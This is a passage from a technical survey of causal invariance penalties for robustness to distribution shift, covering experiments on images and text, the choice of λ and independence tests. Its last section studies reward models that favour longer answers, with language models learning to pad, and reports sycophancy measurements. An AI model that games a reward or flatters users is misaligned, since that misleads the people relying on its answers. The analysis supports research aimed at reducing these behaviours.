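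The most direct remedy is a larger batch. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024, and their rarer combinations of label and attribute each made up 15% of the data, or about 154 cases per batch. Kaur and colleagues used only 16 images per environment for Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land are about 1% of the training images, so most batches probably contained none. Conditioning on the environment as well splits these combinations into even smaller groups.

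One can also draw equal numbers of images from each combination of label and attribute. If the label-conditional constraint is correct, a second benefit is that background no longer predicts the label in the resampled data, so using it no longer lowers the ordinary loss. But the few minority images are then repeated so often that the network may memorise them.

### Experiments with images

In 2022, Kaur and colleagues tested their method on three image collections in which they knew how the attribute was linked to the label. In the first, a small network sorted handwritten digits into two classes. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the best possible accuracy from the digit's shape was 75%. The colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The network scored 30.9% in the test environment after ordinary training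 and 70.4% after training with the label-conditional penalty on colour. None of the 14 other algorithms exceeded 50%.

However, those algorithms were given each example's environment but not its colour. If the two labels are equally common, both training environments have equal numbers of each colour, so a penalty that enforces φ(X) ⊥ E does not discourage the use of colour. The label-conditional penalty on E does, but only weakly. Within each label, the share of a given colour differs by 10 percentage points between the environments, and the penalty depends on the square of this difference. For a representation of colour alone, with σ = 1, this penalty is 0.016, compared with 1.57 for a penalty that uses the recorded colour. The experiment therefore shows the value of recording the attribute at least as much as the value of choosing the right constraint.

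Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study this weakness in a linear model without a recorded attribute in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* When the environments differ in how the unstable features relate to the label, the number of cases needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures that difference, so halving γ quadruples the number of cases. If the environments do not differ in this way, even unlimited data may not reveal the stable features. A few very different environments can thus be more useful than many similar ones. Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature but, under an unproven assumption about computational hardness, no fast algorithm could.

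The second dataset, small NORB, gives a better comparison of constraints because every penalty tested on it used the recorded attribute. It contains photographs of toys in five categories. Lighting was strongly correlated with category in the training environments (0.90 and 0.95) and unrelated to it in the test environment.

| Constraint on φ(X) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
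| independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| independent of lighting given the environment | 76.2% |
| independent of lighting given the label | 79.7% |
| independent of lighting given the label and the environment | 85.4% |

Only the last constraint is correct, because the category determined the lighting and the environments contained different toys. On the coloured digits, whose shapes had the same distribution in every environment, conditioning on the environment as well made little difference (70.4% against 69.7%).

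Even the wrong constraints did better than ordinary training on small NORB, perhaps because any pressure against using lighting helped. But this advantage depended on λ. With the constraint that conditions on the environment alone, accuracy fell below 40% as λ rose from 1 to 100, but it hardly changed with the correct constraint.

In a version with two attributes, the category determined the lighting, and the camera angle varied independently of the category. Applying the correct constraint to each attribute gave an accuracy of 69.6%. Swapping the two constraints gave 65.1%, close to the 64.0% from ordinary training.

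The results on Waterbirds are less clear. Kaur and colleagues' method had the highest worst-group accuracy, 84.5%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training. The other algorithms used the background as the environment, so C-MMD enforced essentially the same constraint as Kaur and colleagues' method, but it reached only 77.0%. That gap must come from something other than the constraint, such as where in the network the penalty applies. Among the kernel methods, the label-conditional version did better than the marginal one (77.0% against 68.1%), as expected from the graph. Among the adversarial methods, it did worse (69.9% against 78.5%).

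In their supplement, Kaur and colleagues compared the two constraints on synthetic data. Each input consisted of a number X_c between 0 and 1 and a separate attribute, and the label was the fifth or quarter of the range that X_c fell in, with some noise. In agreement with the graphs, the label-conditional constraint did better when the label caused the attribute and when selection linked them, and the marginal constraint did better when they had a hidden common cause. However, the hidden common cause affected the training labels but not the test labels, so that test did not isolate a change in the attribute.

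On the data in which the label caused the attribute, their method scored 89.3%. When the other algorithms used the attribute to define the environments, the best of them scored 75.0%. C-MMD also enforced a correct constraint in that setup but scored only 67.9%, so, as with Waterbirds, the constraint explains only part of the advantage.

Another limitation is that the validation data came from the test distribution. This is common in such experiments, but a developer with no data from the new setting cannot choose λ this way. The results show what a penalty can achieve with a well-chosen λ.

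### Experiments with text

Veitch and colleagues had tested the two penalties a year earlier on BERT, a language model from 2018. In their first experiment, BERT predicted whether a clothing review had a high star rating. They assigned each review a random attribute and marked the attribute by adding one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that the attribute matched the label in 30% of the training data.

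The rating causes the text, so the label-conditional penalty is correct. Because the attribute was artificial, it was possible to swap the suffixes and count how many predictions changed. The label-conditional penalty reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, while the best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty could also make the model insensitive to the suffixes, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

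In the second experiment, the attribute was the reviewer's sentiment. One model predicted whether readers found the review helpful (causal direction), and the other predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" (anti-causal direction). Veitch and colleagues tested the models by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to these changes. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than ordinary training did.

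The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed. In training, sentiment and label matched in 30% of reviews. When they matched in 80%, the model without a penalty predicted helpfulness worse than chance. The penalised models did better after this change, but were slightly less accurate on data like the training data, where using sentiment helped.

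The third experiment used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, and they often used negation words for contradictions. The label-conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

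These experiments support the choice of constraint more directly than the comparisons between image algorithms do, because the models differed only in the penalty and its strength. But Veitch and colleagues created most of the shifts themselves, by resampling reviews or setting the threshold for "helpful".

### Letting the training data choose the constraint

Behnam and Wang try to avoid choosing a constraint in advance. Their method, SaCRL, measures how much the representation φ(X) violates each of three constraints: φ(X) ⊥ E, φ(X) ⊥ E | Y and Y ⊥ E | φ(X). It then gives more weight to the constraints it can satisfy while still predicting well. They report higher accuracy on coloured digits than methods with a fixed constraint.

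The reasoning, which does not always hold, is that a good predictor cannot satisfy a wrong constraint because the constraint forces the model to discard useful information. In the earlier example with the thermometer and its recorded error, the unstable reading satisfied φ(X) ⊥ E | Y and classified every training case correctly. SaCRL's guarantee excludes such cases by assuming that the environments are diverse enough to distinguish the three causal structures. A developer would have to justify that assumption, much as other developers have to justify a graph.

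### Choosing λ and recognising a collapsed model

The right λ depends on the scale of the loss and on the kernel, so researchers usually try values spread over several orders of magnitude. Kaur and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 100, and Veitch and colleagues from 0 to 128. In the pasted collection, the model that uses only the shape has a training loss of 0.33, and the model that also uses the background has a loss of 0.18. The label-conditional penalty, applied to the predicted probabilities with MMD² and σ = 1, is zero for the shape-only model and 0.42 for the model that uses both. The shape-only model therefore has the lower total loss once λ exceeds about 0.35.

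Even then, some dependence remains. If the shape-only model is changed to use the background slightly, the loss falls in proportion to the amount of use, but MMD² rises only in proportion to the square of that amount. For any finite λ, the model with the lowest total therefore still uses the background a little.

Ordinary held-out loss is unsuitable for choosing λ because it would favour λ = 0. If the label-conditional constraint is correct and the held-out data contain every combination of label and attribute, one can reweight the data to make label and attribute independent. In the pasted collection, photographs whose background matches the label get a weight of 0.5/0.9, and the others get 0.5/0.1. The losses then equal those given earlier for a 50% match, where the loss is lower for the shape-only model.

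One can also choose λ, for either constraint, by computing the penalty on a large held-out sample, then recomputing it after each of many random shuffles of the attribute. The recomputed values show how large the penalty would be by chance. For the label-conditional penalty, the attribute is shuffled only among cases with the same label. A reasonable choice is the smallest λ for which the original penalty is no larger than most of the recomputed values.

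If λ is too large, the model may collapse to a constant prediction. With two equally common labels, the signs are a cross-entropy near 0.69 and an accuracy near 50%. On Kaur and colleagues' coloured digits, invariant risk minimization scored 50.0% (standard error 0.1) and ordinary training scored 30.9%, but a constant prediction would also score about 50%. In Veitch and colleagues' MNLI experiment, too strong a penalty made the model give every input the same label, so its accuracy on the worst group was zero.

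It also helps to compute the penalty that was not used in training. No useful model of the pasted collection can satisfy both constraints, so a good model should have a label-conditional penalty near zero and a clearly positive marginal penalty, such as the 0.32 for shape in the table above. If both penalties are near zero, λ is probably too large.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) adds a second loss term that rewards dependence between each feature and its own label, to keep the features informative. Such a term makes collapse less likely, but it also rewards any shortcut that predicts the label, so the developer may need a larger λ.

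## Checking the graph and the trained model against data

Every constraint so far came from a hand-drawn graph, and data can reveal some of the graph's mistakes. A developer can first check the graph, then the link between attribute and label, and then whether the trained model satisfies its constraint. Finally, the developer can compare the model with an ordinarily trained one on a naturally occurring shift.

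### Testing the independences that the graph implies

The first check can use only recorded variables, and the animal's shape X_c is not recorded. In the graph of ordinary photographs, where the region R affects both shape and background, the main testable implication is that the label Y is independent of the background A given R.

Suppose one region supplies 500 photographs on grass, 60% of them labelled "cow", and 500 on sand, 50% of them labelled "cow". The standard error of the difference, its typical sampling error, is

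√(0.6 × 0.4/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500) = 0.031

The observed difference of 0.10 is more than three times as large, so chance is a poor explanation. This is evidence against the graph even without assuming faithfulness, because d-separation is sound.

The failed check does not show which assumption is wrong. The graph may be missing an arrow from Y to A, or a filter that depends on both. The region variable R may also be too coarse. If R records only the country, and the wetter parts of a country have both more cows and more grass, conditioning on R leaves part of the path open.

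Some true independences will also fail their tests by chance. If a graph implies 20 true independences and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one fails is 64% if the tests are independent. Testing each at the 0.25% level keeps that chance below 5%.

A pass is weaker evidence, partly because other graphs imply the same independences. The graphs A ← R → Y, A → R → Y and A ← R ← Y all imply Y ⊥ A | R. Such graphs are called *Markov equivalent*. If no variables are hidden, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose two parents are not directly connected. Choosing between equivalent graphs requires outside knowledge, for example that a background cannot change the region where the photographer worked.

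Some graphs imply no testable independence. In the pasted collection, Y causes A, A affects the pixels X, and the hidden shape links X to Y, so every pair of recorded variables is connected. Including a second website with a different pasting rule adds the edge E → A. The graph then implies that Y ⊥ E and that X ⊥ E given A and Y, and it is testable because data could contradict either.

### Identifying the link between attribute and label

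The three-step test by Kaur and colleagues, described earlier, uses independences from E to determine why A and Y are linked. It assumes, among other things, that X_c does not vary with E and that the data include every attribute.

The first test is whether Y is independent of E given A. Conditioning on A blocks the path between Y and E under selection, but opens it if Y causes A or if Y and A share a hidden common cause U (Y ← U → A ← E). The independence therefore holds only under selection.

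If the first test fails, the second test checks whether X is independent of E given A and Y. If Y causes A, the path is E → A ← Y ← X_c → X. Conditioning on A opens the collider, but conditioning on Y blocks the path. If A and Y instead share a hidden cause U, the path is E → A ← U → Y ← X_c → X. A and Y are then both colliders, so conditioning on them opens the whole path. The order of the tests matters because selection would also pass the second one.

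The next table shows the two tests on a pair of invented websites for each kind of link.

- *Selection:* website 1 puts grass behind a random half of its animals and website 2 behind a random 70%. Both then keep every photograph whose background matches its label, but only one mismatch in nine.
- *Y causes A:* the background matches the label in 90% of photographs on website 1 and 80% on website 2.
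- *Hidden common cause:* the photographs come from the Farm and Desert albums, whose careless annotator writes "cow" on every Farm picture. The background matches the album in 90% of photographs on website 1 and 80% on website 2.

| Link | Labelled "cow" among photos on grass (site 1, site 2) | Cow shapes among photos on sand labelled "cow" (site 1, site 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90 |
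| Y causes A | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.91, 0.83 |

Nobody recorded the shapes, so for the second test a developer would have to compare the images directly, for example with the maximum mean discrepancy.

The procedure can go wrong if the websites do not differ in how A arises. The first test then passes whatever the link is, and the developer always concludes selection, which gives the wrong constraint if the real link is a hidden common cause. Small samples have a similar effect, because the developer treats a failure to detect dependence as independence. Both conclusions that follow from a pass, selection and "Y causes A", call for the label-conditional constraint, so too little data biases the procedure towards it.

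An unrecorded attribute causes the opposite mistake. If the second website also uses a different camera, E has an arrow into X. The second test then fails even if Y causes A, and the developer wrongly adopts the marginal constraint.

The same happens if X_c varies between environments. Both tests then fail for every link, so the conclusion is always a hidden common cause. The graphs provide a partial safeguard. If Y causes A or the two have a hidden common cause, Y is independent of E without conditioning. If selection links them, Y is independent of E given A. So if Y depends on E both with and without conditioning on A, none of the three graphs fits.

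This safeguard would not help with data like the toy photographs of small NORB if every environment had the same mix of categories. The environments contain different toys, so the images differ even within a category, and the procedure would report a hidden common cause when the category actually determined the lighting. In the experiments described earlier, the correct constraint improved performance by nine percentage points.

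Kaur and colleagues therefore expect the user to supply the type of link in most applications, but the type can be debatable too. They classify a patient's position during a scan as sharing a hidden cause with the diagnosis, because patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill. But if staff scanned some patients lying down because the disease had made them too weak to stand, the disease caused the position, and the label-conditional constraint applies.

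### Testing the trained model within each label

Training lowers the penalty on the training data, so the developer has to test the constraint on other cases. To test the label-conditional constraint most simply, the developer compares the share of held-out photographs labelled "cow" that the model classifies as cows on grass with the share on sand, then does the same for those labelled "camel".

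The main difficulty is the small number of photographs whose background doesn't match the label. Suppose 10,000 held-out photographs are split equally between two labels, and the background matches in 95% of each group. Each label then has 4,750 matches but only 250 mismatches. For a proportion near one half, the standard error is √(0.25/250), or about 0.03, among the mismatches and 0.007 among the matches. The standard error of the difference between the two proportions is therefore about 0.03, almost all of it from the 250 mismatches.

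The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real violation. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 9 percentage points here. If the model is right about 90% of the time, the standard error is smaller, and a difference of about 5 points is enough.

A violation too small to detect can still reduce accuracy substantially under dataset shift. If a model's accuracy is 9 points higher on matches than on mismatches, its overall accuracy falls by 0.9 × 9, or about 8 points, when the share of matches drops from 95% to 5%. A confidence interval for the difference is therefore more informative than a statement that the model passed.

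With four equal-sized environments, also conditioning on the environment leaves about 62 mismatches for each label in each environment and doubles the standard error.

A developer could halve the error by collecting either 30,000 more photographs in the usual mix or 750 more mismatches for each label. Choosing cases by label and background does not bias the comparison, because it leaves the distribution of images within each combination unchanged.

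The predicted probabilities may depend on the background even if the yes-or-no predictions do not. The shuffling test described earlier for choosing λ can check both the probabilities and φ(X) for this dependence. No test of this kind can establish that changing the background would leave each prediction the same, as the examples of independence without invariance showed.

### The limits of conditional-independence tests

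With two labels, testing the constraint requires two ordinary comparisons, one for each label, and the only problem is the number of cases. With a continuous label, such as a risk score, hardly any two cases share a label. Shah and Peters (2020) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if a test for continuous variables has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which the conditional independence holds, then its power is also at most 5% against every distribution in which the independence fails, however large the sample.

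A tiny change to the conditioning variable can turn dependence into independence. Suppose φ(X) and A are dependent given the score Y. If we round every score to six decimal places and write the value of A into the digits that follow, the new score determines A exactly. A then doesn't vary among cases with the same score, so it is independent of φ(X) given the score. No score has changed by more than about a millionth, so a test that usually detects the dependence in the original data would usually report dependence in the altered data too, which would be a false alarm.

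Useful tests therefore have to exclude such distributions by assumption, for instance by requiring that the distribution of A change smoothly with Y. Shah and Peters' proposed measure, GCM, requires regressions on the conditioning variable to be accurate enough. It detects only dependence that appears as a covariance, so it can miss other kinds, as we saw with training penalties.

Even a valid test can mislead if two effects nearly cancel. In the earlier screening example, half the patients in the first hospital are sick, and a sign appears on the scans of 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Suppose 40% of the patients in a second hospital are sick, and its scanner shows the sign in 84% of the sick and 12% of the healthy.

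| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| P(sick \| sign) | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| P(sick \| no sign) | 0.111 | 0.108 |

Both the prevalence and the measurement have changed, so the graph has arrows from E into Y and X. But P(Y | X) is almost the same in the two hospitals. With 1,000 patients from each, the standard error of the difference in the first row is about 0.025, and detecting that difference reliably would take well over 100,000 patients per hospital. A developer looking for stable relations would accept P(Y | X) as stable, although P(sick | sign) is only 0.33 in the earlier screening programme, with the first hospital's scanner and a prevalence of 10%.

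### Causal features and ordinary training on natural shifts

In most of the benchmarks on which penalties did well, the researchers had constructed the shift themselves. The evidence from natural shifts is less favourable. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied 16 classification tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on some of each data set's natural domains, such as groups of survey respondents, and tested them on others.

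For each task, they used published research and expert advice to sort the features. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. A larger group of "arguably causal" features added those whose effect is uncertain or runs both ways. Of the 25 features for predicting diabetes, four were causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 were at least arguably causal. High blood pressure was anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

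In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the old and the new domains. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal-only models did little more than predict the most common label. Their drop in accuracy from the old domain to the new one was significantly larger in seven tasks and smaller in only one, where they predicted the most common label.

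In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimization and similar methods did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found a causal feature in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

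Their sorting of the features probably contains mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain the result. They trained models on 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and none did significantly better than a model trained on the full set, except in a task about whether students answer questions correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain, although the skill is almost certainly a cause of answering correctly.

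Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theorems showing that a predictor that uses all the causes of the label has the lowest worst-case error if the mechanism that produces the label stays the same and the features may change without limit. They argue that these conditions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. Their causal selections may omit some causes, in which case even P(Y | causal features) can change. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

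The shift may have to be large before the shape-only model does better than the model that uses both shape and background. In the photo example, the background matched the label in 90% of the training photographs, and the model that uses both has the lower loss as long as the background matches the label in more than 75% of the new photographs.

These experiments also provide little evidence about shortcuts that a developer has already identified, because the models used different sets of features or treated the domains as environments, and none had a penalty on a recorded attribute whose link to the label was known to change. Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where causal methods may help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system. They still think the proponents of causal methods bear the burden of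 proof and should supply real data sets where the methods succeed.

### Average or worst-case accuracy

A test on one new domain per task measures typical performance, whereas the theorems concern the worst case. The best model by one measure can differ from the best by the other. Suppose the background matches the label 90% of the time on nine new websites and 10% of the time on a tenth. The model that uses both shape and background has an average loss of 0.26, but its loss on the tenth website is 0.97. The shape-only model has an average loss of 0.33.

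Which model is better depends on the consequences of its errors. For a company that sorts holiday photographs on all ten websites, the average is probably the right measure. If the ten websites were hospitals and the errors were missed diagnoses, the worst case would matter more, because one hospital's patients would bear most of the harm. But a worst-case guarantee is only useful if the family of distributions is realistic, since including shifts that will never occur gives up accuracy for no benefit.

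Reporting the result for each environment separately lets readers apply either measure, but it requires several environments that the developer did not use to train the model or choose λ.

### Hidden causes as an explanation

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden confounding explains why models that use every feature succeed. In their graph, a hidden variable U affects both X and Y, and its distribution differs between environments (E → U). The path E → U → Y does not pass through X, so P(Y | X) is not stable. Another feature that U affects can help because it carries information about U, even if the feature itself has no effect on Y.

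One of their examples is predicting who receives food stamps, where state policy may be such a U. Suppose, in invented numbers, that 80% of low-income households receive food stamps under a generous policy and 40% under a strict one. The generous policy covers 20% of these households in the training data and 80% in the new data. A recorded feature W, such as receipt of another benefit, matches the policy in 90% of cases.

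| Low-income households | Training data | New data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(food stamps), ignoring W | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| P(food stamps \| W suggests generous) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| P(food stamps \| W suggests strict) | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

W does not block the path from E to Y, but using it more than halves the change. This works only if the link between W and the policy is stable.

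Reddy and colleagues ran experiments on eight of the data sets that Nastl and Hardt had used. In new domains, gradient-boosted trees averaged 69.9% accuracy with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. An ordinary neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with the full set (73.8% against 73.3%). So the large gain came from adding the arguably causal features, and the remaining features made little difference.

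There is weaker evidence that hidden confounding is the reason. Reddy and colleagues found that P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) differ between domains in all eight data sets. Hidden confounding would produce this pattern, but so would separate arrows from E into X and Y. Their measurements are also doubtful. Reddy and colleagues measure the change in P(Y | X) by the mutual information between Y and E given X. This cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no label, but seven of the eight values they report are close to 2.

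Reddy and colleagues go on to argue that models should learn relations specific to each environment. The proof for the case X → Y uses two inequalities about mutual information, written I:

I(φ; E | Y) − I(φ; E) ≥ 0

I(Y; E | φ) − I(Y; E) ≤ 0

The two left-hand sides are always equal by a standard identity, so both inequalities can hold only if both sides are zero, which hidden confounding does not guarantee. The food-stamp example does not depend on this argument.

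### What partial knowledge is worth with few labelled cases

Developers often have some labelled cases from the new environment. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines when causal knowledge helps developers use those cases better. It covers linear regression with plenty of data from the old environment and n labelled cases from the new one.

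Partial knowledge of the graph and the shift gives a list of candidate feature sets. In one example, a model predicts skin cancer in a new population, and nobody knows whether the shift affects one of the symptoms. One candidate set contains only the causes of the disease, and the other adds this symptom. If the symptom's mechanism has not changed, the larger set is stable too and may predict better.

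Their procedure fits one model per candidate set to the old data, then uses the new cases in two steps.

1. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from those of a model fitted to the new cases alone. If none remains, use that model.
2. Combine the remaining candidates into one predictor, discard those that are too far from it, and repeat until nothing changes.

The first step keeps the result from being much worse than it would be without the old data. The benefit depends on the *margin*, the difference in risk between the best candidate and the others in the new environment. With M candidates, the procedure can benefit from the list of candidates if the margin is at least on the order of log(M)/n, the old data are plentiful and the distribution of the features has not changed too much. If the margin is smaller, Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably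 match the better candidate.

With eight candidates (M) and 100 new cases (n), log(M)/n is about 0.02, ignoring constants that depend on the scale of the data. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may require a margin of the order of √(log(M)/n), or about 0.14.

In the earlier example, where X1 causes Y and X2 is Y plus noise, the margin depends on the variance of that noise. The predictor that uses both X1 and X2 was fitted when the variance was 1. If the variance becomes v, this predictor's error is about 0.08 + 0.83v, compared with 10 for the predictor that uses only X1. The margin is 9 in favour of using both at v = 1, zero at v = 12, and 73 in favour of X1 alone at v = 100. When v is near 12, a few new cases are not enough to identify the better predictor, but choosing the wrong one adds little error.

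Large shifts therefore make causal knowledge more valuable, as in Nastl and Hardt's simulations. Kostin and colleagues also suggest two reasons why invariant predictors often perform worse than ordinarily trained ones on realistic benchmarks. The training environments may not identify the stable features, and the stable features may predict weakly. Labelled cases from the new environment can reveal weak prediction before deployment.

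### Learning without a known structure

During training, SaCRL chooses among three constraints, each corresponding to a different causal structure. Behnam and Wang tested how often it selects the right structure. On synthetic data from the three structures, it selected correctly in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 cases and at least 95% with 5,000. On data simulated from three published causal graphs, the rate was between 75% and 95%, and was lowest where the competing constraint was hardest to distinguish from the true one.

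One of the three candidates is always correct in these tests, but this may not be true of real data. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Behnam and Wang trained on three of these styles at a time, and the selected structure depended on which style they left out. A permutation test rejected all three constraints in every case (p < 0.05), so Behnam and Wang describe the selected structure only as the closest of the three. In two of the four cases, SaCRL's confidence was in a range where its selection had been correct in only 65% of synthetic runs.

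SaCRL still had the highest average accuracy on PACS, 64.3% compared with 62.2% for ordinary training, and it led by 3 to 4 points on two other image collections. However, Behnam and Wang chose λ using accuracy on the test domains, which a developer could not do before deployment. They also kept the pretrained image network fixed in all but one comparison. When they trained the whole network and tested on photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ordinary training scored 95.1%.

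On the coloured digits, SaCRL selected the intended structure in 92% of runs and scored 45.2% on the reversed colours, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training. With two classes, guessing would score about 50%, so the model was still relying on colour. Finding the right constraint did not ensure that training enforced it, so the developer would still have to test the finished model within each label.

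## Two worked cases from language-model alignment

### A reward model that learns to favour length

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers to prompts. Developers train it on pairs of answers where raters have marked the one they prefer, then train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

Raters tend to prefer the longer answer. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used about 700,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one around 60% of the time. They point out that if the figure were 80%, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy just by counting words. A language model trained with such a reward model would learn to pad its answers.

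The graph resembles the one for cows and camels. For each pair, X is the text of the prompt and both answers, Y is the answer the rater preferred, the attribute A is which answer is longer, and X_c is quality, meaning which answer responds better to the prompt. The arrows are X_c → Y and X_c → X ← A. The prompt affects the length and quality of both answers, but it doesn't give either one an advantage because both respond to the same prompt.

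The shift comes from training the language model. Training can make the model's answers longer without making them better, so E, which separates the raters' pairs from the answers written later, has an arrow into A. If the answers also improve, E has an arrow into X_c too.

### Three explanations for the preference

Even if raters judge only quality, length may correlate with it, because a writer who puts in more effort may produce an answer that is both better and longer. This gives the path X_c ← effort → A. Effort plays the same role here as region does in the graph of ordinary photographs, so neither the marginal nor the label-conditional constraint is correct. A correct constraint would condition on effort, but developers rarely have data on it. If better answers need more words, an arrow joins X_c and A, and conditioning on other variables cannot d-separate them.

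In both versions the graph implies Y ⊥ A given X_c, since length adds no information about the label once we know the quality. But requiring Y ⊥ A given φ(X) would not keep length out of the model. A representation that encoded only length would satisfy this requirement, because length cannot vary once φ(X) is fixed.

Alternatively, raters may prefer longer responses, so A → Y. If length and quality have no other link, Y is a collider on the path X_c → Y ← A, so the marginal constraint is correct and the label-conditional one is wrong, as in the earlier example of recorded crimes. Because this preference biases the labels, a model that ignores length will be less accurate on held-out preferences.

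Finally, a hidden factor U may affect both length and label. For example, one of the two answers may come from a language model that writes long, attractively formatted answers, and raters may like the formatting. The path is X_c → Y ← U → A, and the marginal constraint is again correct. If that model also writes better answers, U has an arrow into X_c as well, and neither constraint is correct unless someone recorded which model wrote each answer.

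The table gives an invented example of each explanation. Each entry is the probability that an answer is the better of its pair. If length accompanies quality, the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs, and raters choose the better answer 90% of the time. If raters prefer length, they choose the better answer 95% of the time when it is longer and 65% when it is shorter. In the hidden-factor case, they choose the better answer 95% of the time when it is better formatted and 65% when it is worse formatted, and the better-formatted answer is longer in 90% of pairs.

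| Explanation | Longer answers | Shorter answers | Longer and preferred | Shorter and preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length accompanies quality | 80% | 20% | 97% | 69% |
| Raters prefer length | 50% | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| Hidden factor | 50% | 50% | 74% | 89% |

The longer answer wins in 74%, 65% and 62% of pairs respectively, so a developer cannot tell from a preference for longer answers which explanation is right. The developer can narrow the possibilities by padding some answers without adding content and asking raters to compare them with the originals. If raters choose the padded versions, they prefer length itself. If they don't, the developer still has to find out who wrote the answers and how.

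Selection can also change the result. The collection that Liu and colleagues used leaves out pairs with similar scores, where scores were available. Suppose length and quality are unrelated, and a rater gives one point to the better answer and one to the longer. Whenever the better answer is shorter, the scores tie and the pair is dropped. In the remaining pairs the better answer is always longer, so the marginal constraint is no longer correct.

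### Adding comparisons to the training data

Liu and colleagues assume that raters ignore length. Their graph contains a signal X_c for how well the answers serve the prompt, and "artifacts" A, which are properties of the answers that do not depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or stock phrases. If A has no arrow into the label Y, d-separation implies that Y ⊥ A given the answers, and also that Y ⊥ A given X_c. The first independence is trivial for length. The text of the answers determines their length, so the independence would hold even if raters preferred longer answers.

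To make the reward model satisfy these independences, they add data instead of a penalty. They combine each pair of answers with the four answers to two other, randomly chosen prompts, which gives 14 new comparisons. In eight of them, an answer written for the prompt wins against one that was not. In the other six, neither answer was written for the prompt, and the label is a tie. An answer taken at random from another prompt is as likely to be longer as shorter, so length does not help predict the labels of these new comparisons.

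Training on the enlarged data need not remove the arrow from artifacts to label, although Liu and colleagues claim that it does. The enlarged data still includes the original pairs, and a model could fit all the new comparisons by checking relevance first, then choosing the longer answer whenever both are relevant.

The reward model nevertheless improved. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A language model trained with the new reward model wrote answers of 1,723 characters on average and had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% against GPT-4, compared with 2,416 characters and 33.5% for one trained with the standard reward model. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3% with answers of 1,559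 characters, so most of the gain in win rate could be achieved by addressing length alone.

Part of the effect may come from a filter. Liu and colleagues kept only the new comparisons on which a standard reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. If that model favoured longer answers, many of its errors would be comparisons in which the longer answer lost. The filter would then select on length and label together, creating a bias towards short answers that offsets the original length bias. In the final training data, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

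Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about labels also has a drawback, because raters may rightly care about properties that do not depend on the prompt, such as safety. The labelling rules can rank an unsafe answer above a harmless one borrowed from another prompt, and they treat two borrowed answers as tied even if only one is safe.

### Penalising dependence on length

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) draws an arrow from length to label, which represents raters' preference for longer answers. Its method uses a maximum mean discrepancy penalty to make the reward independent of length. This is the right constraint for that graph, provided length and quality have no other link. But the penalty compares single answers to different prompts, so the prompt can be a common cause of length and quality. For example, a request for a proof leads to answers that are longer, and more often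 wrong, than a request for a date.

The paper also tests the label-conditional constraint by applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. The paper's graph does not support this version, because the label is a collider between quality and length. Yet this version did much better in an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The table gives the share of test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase "Yes, you are right."

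| Reward model | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| standard | 92.7% |
| reward independent of the phrase | 62.6% |
| reward independent of the phrase, given the label | 19.8% |

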